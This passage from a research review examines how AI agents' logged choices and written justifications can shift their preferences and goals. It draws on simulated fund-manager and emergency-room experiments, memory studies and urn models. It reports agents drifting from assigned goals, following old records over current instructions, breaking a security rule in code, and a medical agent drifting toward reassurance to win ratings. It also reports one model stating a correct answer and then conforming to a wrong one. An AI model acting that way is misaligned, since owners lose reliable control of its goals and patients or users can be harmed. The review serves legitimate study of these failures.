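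Suppose instead that the log is neutral but the owner writes, "I think B is much better." An agent that now favours B may be yielding to him. If so, its answer should depend on who is asking and change back if he changes his mind. Most models yielded in Wu's pressure condition, even though they usually corrected a false account of their choice, so they did not need to forget or misjudge anything to give in. Yielding is often right for the factory, since the owner is entitled to choose the supplier, but it is not evidence of what the agent prefers.

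A changed preference should be steadier. The agent should favor A over B in ratings, rankings and actual orders, whichever colleague asks, and if the change is in how much weight it gives to price, that should carry over to new decisions. The preference may still depend on a line in the log. By this standard the evidence is limited. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin all came from the conversation that contained the essay. Unlike Johansson and colleagues, who retested people, Wu did not ask the models to compare the same answers again after the conversation had ended. Kumaran's finding is the most suggestive, because a bare record of the model's own choice had an effect that the same record from another model did not, but it concerns confidence in facts rather than preferences.

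No published free-choice experiment on a language model seems to have a proper control. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) tests GPT-4o and four other models for "cognitive dissonance", but it uses contradictory prompts and looks for signs such as hedging or sudden changes of position. Brehm's procedure would need to guard against false spread in models, as it does in people, for example by using random pairs, as Selinger and Tapp suggest.

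Models also allow better-controlled experiments than people do. After the first ratings, a researcher could make three copies of the conversation, record in one that the model chose A, record in another that it chose B, and leave the third without a choice. Differences between the copies' second ratings would show the effect of the recorded choice, because the researcher would determine that choice rather than the model's preferences.

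The experiment should not closely resemble a famous one. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave classic psychology experiments to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and compared prompts that named the experiment with prompts that presented it as a routine task. In one experiment, adapted from Solomon Asch's work on conformity, several participants give the same obviously wrong answer before the model replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the task looked routine, but did so 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some of those replies, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. When unfamiliar material replaced the lines that Asch had people compare, the figure fell to 39 per cent. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either description.

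Lehr and colleagues did not name dissonance in their prompts, and Bose did not test whether a familiar procedure is enough to produce the effect when dissonance isn't named. But Bose's results make it risky to treat GPT-4o's response to "freely choose" as a lasting trait. GPT-4o could be reproducing what people are supposed to do in such experiments, and other models might not.

Sunk costs, which keep people committed to past choices, had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120B under any of Bose's conditions. The model was about as willing to abandon a failing project when the description mentioned money already spent as when it did not. In the original studies, the share of people willing to do so differed by about 35 percentage points between the two cases. However, the model was also told that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping would be cheaper, so the better option was clear. In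 the purchasing agent's log, it is not clear whether A or B is better.

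## Goal drift in agents that continue from a record of past actions

In the experiments on attributed choices, the conversation ended soon after the model gave an opinion or picked an answer. An agent keeps acting, and its earlier actions stay in its input while it decides what to do next. Researchers have tested, mostly in a simulated investment fund, whether this record can make an agent drift from its assigned goal.

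### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced the simulation, in which a language model plays the portfolio manager of a fictional firm. Its system prompt gives it one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step represents one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget, reads growth forecasts, looks up emissions, and buys or sells shares. The agent can't serve both goals at once. In one sample quarter, the high-emission stocks grow by 8 to 11 per cent and the low-emission ones by less than 2 per cent.

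The agent's input includes messages with arguments for the other goal. If its goal is low emissions, a pension fund may write that poor returns are hurting retired people, and news articles may describe rivals that dropped their environmental rules and did well. None of the messages instructs the agent to change its goal. Once it starts buying stocks that conflict with that goal, its input also includes articles praising the fund's new direction.

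The drift score is the share of its available money that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it invests in such stocks under pressure. If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues count a negative result as zero, since they are interested only in drift away from the goal.

All four models tested, which date from 2024, drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

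In a harder version, the agent had to pursue one goal for a while as a means to another. An agent whose final goal was low emissions first had to make money until the firm held $5 billion, then notice that it had reached that amount and switch to its final goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of making money, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues altered the record of the money-making phase. When they replaced it with one long message that repeated a single word fragment, most models drifted much less, so the length of text between the instructions and the decision was not the main cause. They also kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had written or done with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these examples, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier replies.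 But an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without adopting the rival goal. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The models that copied most also tended to have drifted most in the original test, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

In a test that bears more closely on written reasons, Arike and colleagues had GPT-4o mini continue from a money-making phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had played, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did on its own record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made investments that counted as drift, which it had not done in any of 240 runs on its own record. The researchers had made sure that both models ended the phase with over 95 per cent of their portfolios in stocks that matched the temporary goal, so the records probably differed less in their trades than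 in what the models wrote about them. Arike and colleagues think the better model's comments helped by keeping the final goal in view. But the swap doesn't isolate the effect of the comments, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

### Taking over from a weaker model

Menon and colleagues ran the simulation again between December 2025 and February 2026 with newer models. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came in a standard version and a "thinking" version that reasons at length before it answers. Their score depends on what the agent holds at a given moment, so an agent that strays can return to zero:

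drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that suit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total money

A fund whose goal is profit might have $100 million, with $60 million in fast-growing stocks, $30 million in low-emission stocks and $10 million in cash. Its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (60 − 30)/100 = 0.35. The score equals the share of money in the wrong stocks if an agent has invested everything, and 0.5 if it holds only cash.

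With profit as the goal, all the newer models stayed at or near zero drift through 30 quarters of pressure to care about emissions, and only GPT-4o mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then placed a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted in another model's input and let that model manage the fund for ten more quarters. In a variant, GPT-4o mini began with a temporary phase of cutting emissions for 16 or 32 quarters, then played ten more quarters before the other model took over. The table shows which models reliably returned to the assigned goal. Its last column covers a separate test, described below, in which the goal changed.

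| Model | After a record that drifted under pressure | After a 16-quarter temporary phase | After a 32-quarter temporary phase | After a reversal of its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | No | No | No | Yes |
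| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

Only GPT-5.1 was resilient throughout. Many of the other models' results varied a good deal from run to run, so a "no" often means that the model recovered in some runs. All the takeovers in the first column began from the same GPT-4o mini run, and a different record might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

The models failed in different ways. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly increased the drift after they took over. In one run, Qwen3-235B's prompt told it to ignore emissions completely, but it explained a purchase by citing "our commitment to sustainability", which it had taken from the record.

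In the runs with a temporary phase, most models named the right goal and put each new budget into fast-growing stocks, but they did not sell the low-emission stocks the fund already held. The models had been told explicitly that earlier investments counted as part of the budget. In a run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B described two of its old holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

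Menon and colleagues count this as drift, and for the owner it is, because the money is in the wrong place. But it is weaker evidence that the agent's preference has changed. An agent that buys fast-growing stocks whenever it has new money still prefers them, much as a buyer can be tied to supplier A by a contract without liking A any better.

Drift was mostly higher after the 32-quarter phase than after the 16-quarter one. Menon and colleagues suggest that longer contexts may increase drift, but the unsold holdings may explain part of the difference. Suppose that quarterly budgets are equal, prices don't change, and GPT-4o mini bought only low-emission stocks. After the shorter record, a successor that invests all its new money correctly but never sells ends its ten quarters with 26 of 36 budgets in the wrong stocks, a score of 0.72. The same behavior after the longer record leaves 42 of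 52 budgets in the wrong stocks, a score of 0.81.

### When the old record served the opposite goal

Because GPT-4o mini's mistakes are an unnatural history for another model to continue from, Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own past actions. An agent managed the fund for profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without sending a message to announce the change, and the same model continued for ten quarters. Throughout, outside messages argued against the current goal. The researchers counted a model as having switched goals if its average drift from the profit goal over those ten quarters was above 0.8.

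Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed. In one failed run, Claude ranked the available stocks by growth, noted that it already owned the top three, and divided its new budget between the best two. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and so did the thinking version of Claude. In one run, it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

That exclamation was wrong about the earlier purchases, which had been correct under the old prompt. The model could have inferred from 15 quarters of profitable trading that its goal was profit. Instead, it did the opposite of rationalizing. It relied on the current prompt and judged its past trading to be a mistake.

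### A weaker effect in the emergency room

Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which an agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its goal is to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity push it to rank patients by medical need. The drift score is the number of pairs in which an uninsured patient is ahead of an insured one, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. A low score here means passing over dying people who lack insurance, so resisting drift is not always admirable. In a queue of two insured and two uninsured patients, at most four pairs can be in the wrong order. If one uninsured patient is first and the other last, two pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

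Here most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after continuing from a record made under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after a temporary phase. Menon and colleagues ran each test only five times. They suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading with many tools, and that differences in the length of the simulations or the models' own values may also matter. It may also help that patients leave the queue when doctors see them, so old decisions disappear without the agent having to reverse them.

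### Which explanations the data can separate

One explanation is that a model continues whatever pattern its input contains. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one, and found that agents give more weight to their own previous replies as a conversation grows. Across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B's average score improved from 54.4 points with its full history to 68.9 when the software cut the history back to the latest round each time it reached twelve rounds. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models persist in earlier reasoning to about the same degree whether it was good or bad.

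Pattern continuation is consistent with the failures after the goal reversal. It may also explain the unsold holdings, since a record of steady buying contains few examples of selling. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 resisted drift.

Menon and colleagues tested whether ambiguous instructions cause drift. They repeated the takeover test with and without the sentence telling the agent to count earlier investments as part of its budget. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently only when the sentence was included. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more, and the other models drifted about as much or slightly less. Ambiguity therefore accounts for much of GPT-5-mini's drift but little of the other models' drift.

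They also tested whether models drift because they give the system prompt too little authority, by adding a user message that asked for the opposite goal. How a model ranked these instructions was a poor guide to whether it would drift. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B came next, yet Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user but still switched goals reliably after the reversal.

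A model might instead treat the record as evidence of what its employer wants. Thirty quarters of green investment that drew praise and no complaints from management are some sign that the firm approves. A new employee might draw the same conclusion from those files, although the prompt's plain instruction to ignore emissions should count for more. Alternatively, the model might be defending actions it takes to be its own, as people do after making a choice.

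The stock-trading results fit both of these explanations, and also pattern continuation. One useful test would be to change only a note at the top of the record. If the note said that an earlier manager had ignored instructions, a model reading the record as evidence should recover, while a model continuing a pattern should be affected much less. To test for defence of past acts, researchers could present the same record as the model's own work or as someone else's. In the takeovers, GPT-4o mini's messages appeared where the model's own would normally be. The reversal test used each model's own record, but Menon and colleagues did not compare it with the same test on another model's record.

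The models' values may also play a part. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents twelve programming tasks and a rule in the system prompt, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule told GPT-5 mini to save time by skipping a security check, the model broke the rule increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth task. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, the model drifted little. As the tasks went on, the agents saw more comments against the rule and also added to their own record of violations, and Saebo and colleagues did not separate the two influences.

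In Menon's takeovers, drift always meant moving towards low emissions. The standard Gemini 2.5 Flash moved that way in the takeovers, when a user asked it to, and after the reversal. A leaning towards environmental goals would explain all three results, though any such leaning was too weak to make the model drift under pressure alone. It can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit when their new prompt asked for low emissions. Their failures are therefore the clearest evidence that an agent's record of its own acts can outweigh its current instructions.

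None of these tests varied whether the record contained reasons. Every stock-trading prompt told the agent to reason out loud before deciding, so the record included both its reasons and its trades. Other studies have removed past reasoning from agents' histories, but they measured the agents' performance rather than their goals. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all past reasoning raised the average score on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks from 0.627 to 0.718.

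*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests that written reasons can strongly steer an agent's actions. The agent's history showed that a file was either locked or unlocked. Using its own reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. When given reasoning written for the unlocked file, it moved the locked one in 43 of 114 cases, nearly as often as it moved the unlocked file with the same reasoning (45). But this reasoning concerned the step the agent was about to take. A note about last month's order may have much less influence, particularly if the agent reasons again before it buys.

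### Agents that repeat stored experiences

Unlike the stock-trading records, the factory's log outlasts a single task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store each finished task and look up the most similar ones when a new task arrives. One agent answered questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output stored with it. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

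Similar questions often have similar answers, so this correlation alone doesn't show that agents copy. Comparing ways of filling the memory gives stronger evidence. Each method began with the same stored examples, and the figures are the percentage of tasks the agent got right.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
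| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks whose result matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, and the difference was clear in two of the three tasks. They repeated their old mistakes and saved the results, which misled them again. When the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones, its performance improved at once, and the improvement grew over time for the agent that stored everything.

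Checking results before storing them protects an agent against repeating errors, but not against repeating arbitrary choices. An order from A and an order from B both keep the packing line running, so either would pass the check. If the purchasing agent happened to choose A, the next order for boxes would be almost the same task, so the agent would find its order from A as the example.

These experiments measure accuracy, and there is less evidence on whether lasting memory changes an agent's goals. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) lists goal drift from accumulated biases in memory as a risk but does not test it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which agents' behaviour diverged markedly after about 1,000 interactions, but describes this figure as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.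 Memory can also help agents keep their goals. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory systems, describes agents that store their high-level goal in memory so that they can return to it. The factory's owner could do the same by putting the instruction to keep the packing line stocked at the top of the log.

Reminders can come from outside the agent too. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to watch search agents and step in when they strayed, for example by getting stuck on a subgoal. One agent had already identified the actress it needed but ran three more searches on the same film. The second model raised scores on seven question-answering tests by 6.66 points on average, with about one intervention per task. The gain shows that an outside check can get a stuck agent moving again, but not whether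 the agent had come to value the search for its own sake or was only repeating itself.

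## The argument from recorded justifications to changed goals

The experiments on people, language models and agents each test part of what might happen to the purchasing agent. An argument that joins the parts has five premises:

1. Accidents settle many choices between nearly equal options.
2. The agent records a reason that presents the act as what it favoured.
3. Later, it reads the record as evidence of its own values.
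4. The recorded reason is general, so it also applies to unlike cases.
5. Nothing outside the record corrects it.

If all five hold, the agent's working goals come to fit what it happened to do. Working goals are the weights and subgoals that guide everyday decisions, such as how much price counts against speed. They could change even if the owner's instruction to keep the packing line stocked at reasonable cost stayed word for word in the agent's input. No study seems to have tested the whole chain, so the evidence for each link has to come from a different source.

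### Accidents in near ties

Language models make some choices by chance. As Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a model scores every possible next word. The software then either takes the word with the highest score or draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores. If the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of A, the random draw gives B almost half the time. Taking the highest score always gives A, but listing B first might be enough to give B the higher score.

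*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly an option's position in the list affected the choices of four small models, and whether having them explain their reasoning before choosing reduced this effect. An estimate of zero means that position had no effect.

| Model | Choosing directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
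| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

Reasoning made the effect of position larger in all four models and reversed its direction in Qwen. The study suggests that the written reasoning may rationalize the bias instead of removing it. But reasoning also made the models' choices more predictable overall, so the larger effect need not mean that position outweighed the options' merits more often. Larger models may also show less position bias.

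If A and B are equally good, the owner loses nothing on the first order when their position in the list decides between them. That accident is only the starting point of the argument. The harm comes from what the agent then writes down.

### Reasons written after the fact

Shkolnikov tested where a model's explanations come from. He gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every conversation was identical up to that point, so the models could not yet have made a particular choice, and their later answers about what they had chosen were spread across all ten options. Shkolnikov then picked an option at random and put it into the transcript. After that, the models' answers matched the random pick about 99 per cent of the time, and their explanations fitted it too.

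The 99 per cent mostly shows that models can read their own transcripts. The explanations are more relevant, because the models gave reasons for choices that a random draw had made. When the transcript contained a choice and a reason for it, they repeated that reason. An agent can therefore recover its real reason later if it recorded it, but may make one up if it had none.

A defender of the purchasing agent could reply that its stated reason, "for its price", might be true, since Slovic's subjects broke ties by what mattered most to them. Reversing the list would settle the question. The form of the log also matters, because an agent required to justify every purchase will record a justification even when it had none.

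### Reading the log as evidence

Bem proposed that people infer what they like from their past acts. Johansson and colleagues quote Ariely and Norton, who call acting on such inferences self-herding.

The closest test with language models is in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), which uses 256 invented recurring tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that cost the same. A log showed that one tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 per cent of its recent runs and the other in 50 to 70 per cent. In a scripted earlier run, an agent used the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the result of the earlier run and one memory note, and said which tool it would use first. The table gives the average for eleven models.

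| Memory note read after the better tool failed by chance | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written as if the run had succeeded | 0.4% |
| The lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| The same, but the writer had to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| A lesson from a neutral instruction that allowed "no change needed" | 3.1% |

The lesson gave the new session no new facts about the tools, but it still led some models away from the tool with more support in their own log. Part of this may have been reasonable caution. The lesson raised the rate by about 18 percentage points in the half of the tasks where a recent failure could be a sign of a current fault, and by about 4 points in the half where the log stated that failures were independent one-off events.

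The models also differed a great deal, so the argument does not apply equally to all agents. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39 per cent of cases after reading its lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance" that did not show the selection was wrong.

Chance decided an outcome in this experiment, whereas it decided the choice itself in the purchasing agent's case. The lessons were also about which tool works, not about what the agent values. A second set of runs is closer to an order from A that arrives without trouble. The earlier agent in these runs had used the worse tool and succeeded by luck, and the lesson had almost no effect (0.4 per cent chose the worse tool, against 0.3 per cent with an irrelevant note). However, the log in those runs contained clear evidence for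 the other tool, and an agent choosing between two equally good suppliers has no such evidence to weigh against its note.

Nakayashiki also planted an order to use the worse tool first, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in 0 and 4 of 1,024 answers, but they chose the worse tool in 12.5 and 10.5 per cent of cases after reading about a failure and the lesson written from it. The reason given in the lesson may explain this difference, but the lesson also matched a failure the models had just read about, and the order had no such support. Four other models often obeyed the order.

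A better objection is that an agent has nothing to infer if it already knows its values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), summarising the research on people, concludes that choices change preferences most often when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain. If the owner had specified that price and speed count equally, the log would be poor evidence for any other weighting. But few owners are that precise, and "reasonable cost" doesn't specify the weights. Some models in the stock-trading simulation followed their old record even when their current instructions clearly contradicted it.

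### A general reason in an unlike case

As the example of supplier C showed, a new weight on price can affect any decision in which price matters, whereas a liking for A cannot. Suppose again that A (8 for price, 6 for speed) and B (6 for price, 8 for speed) tie. The agent takes A by accident, logs price as its reason, and later raises the weight on price from 0.5 to 0.6. Then the packing machine breaks down, and the agent must hire a repair firm. Firm D scores 5 for price and 8 for speed, and firm E scores 8 for price and 4.5 for speed.

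| Weights (price, speed) | Supplier A | Supplier B | Repair firm D | Repair firm E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

The agent would have hired the fast repair firm, but an accident in a list of box suppliers leads it to hire the cheap one. Moving 0.1 of the weight from speed to price changes the gap between two options by 0.1 times the sum of one option's price advantage and the other's speed advantage. This is 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4 for the box suppliers and 0.1 × (3 + 3.5) = 0.65 for the repair firms, so the log entry affects the repair decision more than the next order for boxes. The repair decision flips once the weight on price passes 7/13, or about 0.54.

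Hornsby and Love's experiments suggest why the named reason would account for most of the change. They had about a thousand people design a toy robot, then introduced a second robot with all the features each person had rejected. Both robots turned round to reveal random patterns on their backs. People liked the pattern that was only on their own robot best, the pattern on both robots less, and the pattern that was only on the other robot least. The features that distinguish a choice from its alternative seem to gain the most appeal, and for A the distinguishing feature was price.

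User traits stored in an agent's memory do affect its work on unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 105 professional tasks together with memories of a user's private life. Some memories described someone who always picks the cheapest option, which could lead the agent to choose cheaper service tiers or fewer retries at work. Across this and four other traits, the models changed 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings for the worse, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories.

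Three widely used memory programs did not prevent this. They often dropped the personal context and stored the trait as a general directive, much as someone keeping a log might shorten "chose A for its price" to "buys on price". When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, its rate fell only from 50 to 33 per cent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the one model whose inner workings they examined, the memories shifted its internal state in the same direction as an explicit instruction to act on the trait. Pushing the state back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

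Dabas and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst case, because they refined each scenario to produce as much drift as possible. When they paired each task with memories written for a different one, the effect fell to 41 per cent of its original size in GPT-5.4 and to 85 per cent in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The traits also belonged to the user, and an agent has some reason to follow its user's tastes that does not apply to its own accidental choices.

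*Remembered as Brief* (2026) found a weaker effect in a less contrived setting. Five assistants wrote their own notes after a chat in which a user made a passing remark connected with anxiety and numbers. Between 78 and 100 per cent of the notes turned the remark into a general point to remember, compared with at most 5 per cent when the user had made no such remark. But only DeepSeek then left important information out of a later answer clearly more often than after the same chat without the remark, by 8 percentage points.

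### Correction from outside

The claim that nothing outside the record corrects the preference is too strong, because the owner might complain, deliveries might come late, or the agent might compare the suppliers again. The weaker claim that the available corrections tend to miss an arbitrary preference is enough for the argument.

Nobody has cause to complain about a supplier that is as good as its rival. Even when evidence of a mistake arrives, agents may discount it. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that research agents often kept opening web pages from their own search even though the summaries already showed that the search had failed. Feedback can also reinforce the wrong behavior. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a medical agent that stored users' ratings of its advice. Users gave low ratings to cautious advice that proved unnecessary and high ratings to reassurance,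 while patients harmed by reassurance often could not leave a rating. As a result, the agent drifted from protecting users to earning good ratings.

Corrections also work poorly if they do not reach the log. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied personal agents that had saved false claims in their notes. In one agent program, retracting a claim in conversation reduced failures in related later chats only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent, while having the agent edit its notes reduced them to 30.3 per cent. Even deleting an entry may not be enough, because an error in one note shapes the agent's behaviour, and the agent then writes new notes from that behaviour. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this error reproduction. The factory's owner could delete "chose A for its price" and overlook a later summary that reads "we buy on price".

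### How repeated choices accumulate

A preference can also build up from a log that records no reasons, if each order makes another order from the same supplier more likely. Pólya's urn is a simple model of this from probability theory. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes the original version, in which an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

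Each supplier corresponds to a colour, so the chance of ordering from a supplier is proportional to one plus the number of past orders placed with it. If the agent responds more strongly to its record, the chance might instead be proportional to the square of that number.

| Orders so far, all from A | Chance that the next is from A, proportional rule | Chance that the next is from A, squared rule |
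|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 9/10 |

Under the proportional rule, every split of the orders is equally likely. The chance that the first two orders both go to A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both go to B is also 1/3, so the chance of one each is 1/3 too. After ten orders, each count from 0 to 10 for A has a chance of 1/11. A's share eventually settles at a value between 0 and 1, as *A note on Pólya urns* (2025) states, but nobody can predict which value. With this starting point, the long-run share is above 90 per cent or below 10 per cent only one time in five.

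Under the squared rule, one supplier eventually gets all the orders. If the first order goes to A, there is a 59 per cent chance that the next ten do too, compared with about 17 per cent under the proportional rule. After that first order, the agent has a 54 per cent chance of never ordering from B.

*Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes a theorem by Rubin that explains the difference. We can give each supplier a clock that rings when its next order is due, after an average wait of 1 divided by the supplier's current weight. Under the squared rule the waits average 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. A supplier would therefore receive endless orders in a finite time, and the first to do so leaves the other with only a finite number. Under the proportional rule the waits average 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit,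 so both suppliers keep receiving orders. *On a preferential attachment and generalized Pólya's urn model* (2012) puts the dividing line at an exponent of 1. If the response is weaker than proportional, such as a square root, the shares return to half each and the effect of the early accident disappears.

Under the proportional rule, it is impossible to tell from the orders alone whether they created the agent's taste or revealed it. Another agent that never consults its log but has a fixed taste for A, with every strength from 0 to 1 equally likely, would produce the same sequences of orders with the same probabilities. The squared rule can be distinguished from a fixed taste because the sequence of the choices affects their probability. A, A, B has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, while A, B, A has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. With a fixed taste, the two would be equally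 likely.

Economists have recently studied the same problem in a more general form. In their standard models of changing tastes, past choices predict later ones only because they reveal tastes that develop independently of those choices. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) also lets past choices change tastes, and proves that this can produce patterns of choice that the standard models cannot. An observer with enough data could therefore sometimes tell whether past choices had changed a person's tastes or only revealed them.

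Some evidence suggests that language models respond more than proportionally to their records. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from a store of notes and add each answer to it, without deleting anything. When 90 per cent of the notes were false at the start, the runs mostly ended near one extreme or the other. Only 3.6 per cent of 220 runs finished in a middle range that would have held 20.6 per cent if the runs had spread evenly. A simulated reader that copied at a constant rate finished there in 113 of 300 runs. The models differed because they copied a false answer more readily when they retrieved more copies of it.

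The questions were factual, and the results depended heavily on how the software selected notes, so they do not show which rule a purchasing agent would follow. Two findings are still relevant to how an owner might intervene. The same number of verified notes helped more when the researchers added them early, as one would expect if the first few choices matter most. When the researchers admitted only new notes that agreed with the existing ones, false notes grew to 99.3 per cent of the store, because the check favoured whichever answer already had a majority.

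### Records that hold an agent to its goal

A log can also protect an agent's goals. Wu's models were better at rejecting a false account of their choice when they could still see their reasons. If an entry kept the whole comparison ("A 8 and 6, B 6 and 8, equal weights"), a later session could work out that the suppliers had tied.

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent record each decision with its time and what it depends on, send relevant news to that decision, and check it again before acting. An order based on A's price in May would then come up for review when the price changed, whereas a reason recorded only as "for its price" could remain in place after the price had changed.

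Discarding the history can also hurt performance. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) removed the list of earlier candidates from the input of agents searching for good ones. The agents became less attached to what they had already tried and explored more uncertain options. Their scores rose on some datasets and fell on others, since staying close to earlier successes is sometimes the right strategy.

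The owner's instruction can also correct the agent's drift, as a changed instruction did for several models in the stock-trading simulation. This works best when the drift contradicts the instruction. "Reasonable cost" is compatible with a weight on price of either 0.5 or 0.6, so it is less likely to correct a drift from one to the other.

An agent can also come to like a means more without changing its end. An agent that always buys from A out of habit keeps the line stocked just as well as one that chooses afresh each time. Even with the new weights, the agent hires the cheap repair firm to get the line running, and by the owner's equal weights the mistake lowers the score by only 0.25 points. So the five premises give stronger support for a change in how the agent makes trade-offs than for a change in its final goal.

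The boundary is not secure, however. Shen and colleagues describe teams of agents in which one member checks the others' work and rejects results that already meet the task, because it gives too much weight to its role of admitting only answers beyond doubt. This happens even though nobody has changed the team's goal. If the purchasing agent's weight on price kept rising with each entry, it would eventually accept repairs so slow that the packing line stood idle, and it would matter little to the owner whether the agent's final goal was technically unchanged.

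### A log that marks the choice as arbitrary

Now suppose the entry reads "A and B tied; took A because it was first in the list." Accidents still decide near ties, and the owner may still never check the log. But the argument also assumes that the agent records a reason presenting the act as what it favoured, and here it doesn't. The entry is therefore no evidence that the agent cares about price, and it contains no general reason that the agent could apply when choosing a repair firm.

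The entry is also an adequate justification. *The Concept of Picking*, a philosophical article, argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The agent would need a reason that favours A to justify choosing it over B, but the facts that both suppliers were acceptable and the factory needed boxes are plausibly enough to justify picking A.

Such a mark helps only if it is accurate. Chen and colleagues found that labels showing where a note came from had no effect unless they tracked whether the note was true. An agent that believes it chose because of price will not label its choice as arbitrary. Better instructions for writing notes help some models but not others. Nakayashiki's instruction to judge the decision by what was known beforehand cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of worse choices from 12.5 per cent to zero, but Mistral Large 4's rate rose from 16.9 to 18.4 per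 cent. It is safer for the software to make the mark. It could ask the agent to choose twice, with the list reversed the second time, and record a tie whenever the answers differ.

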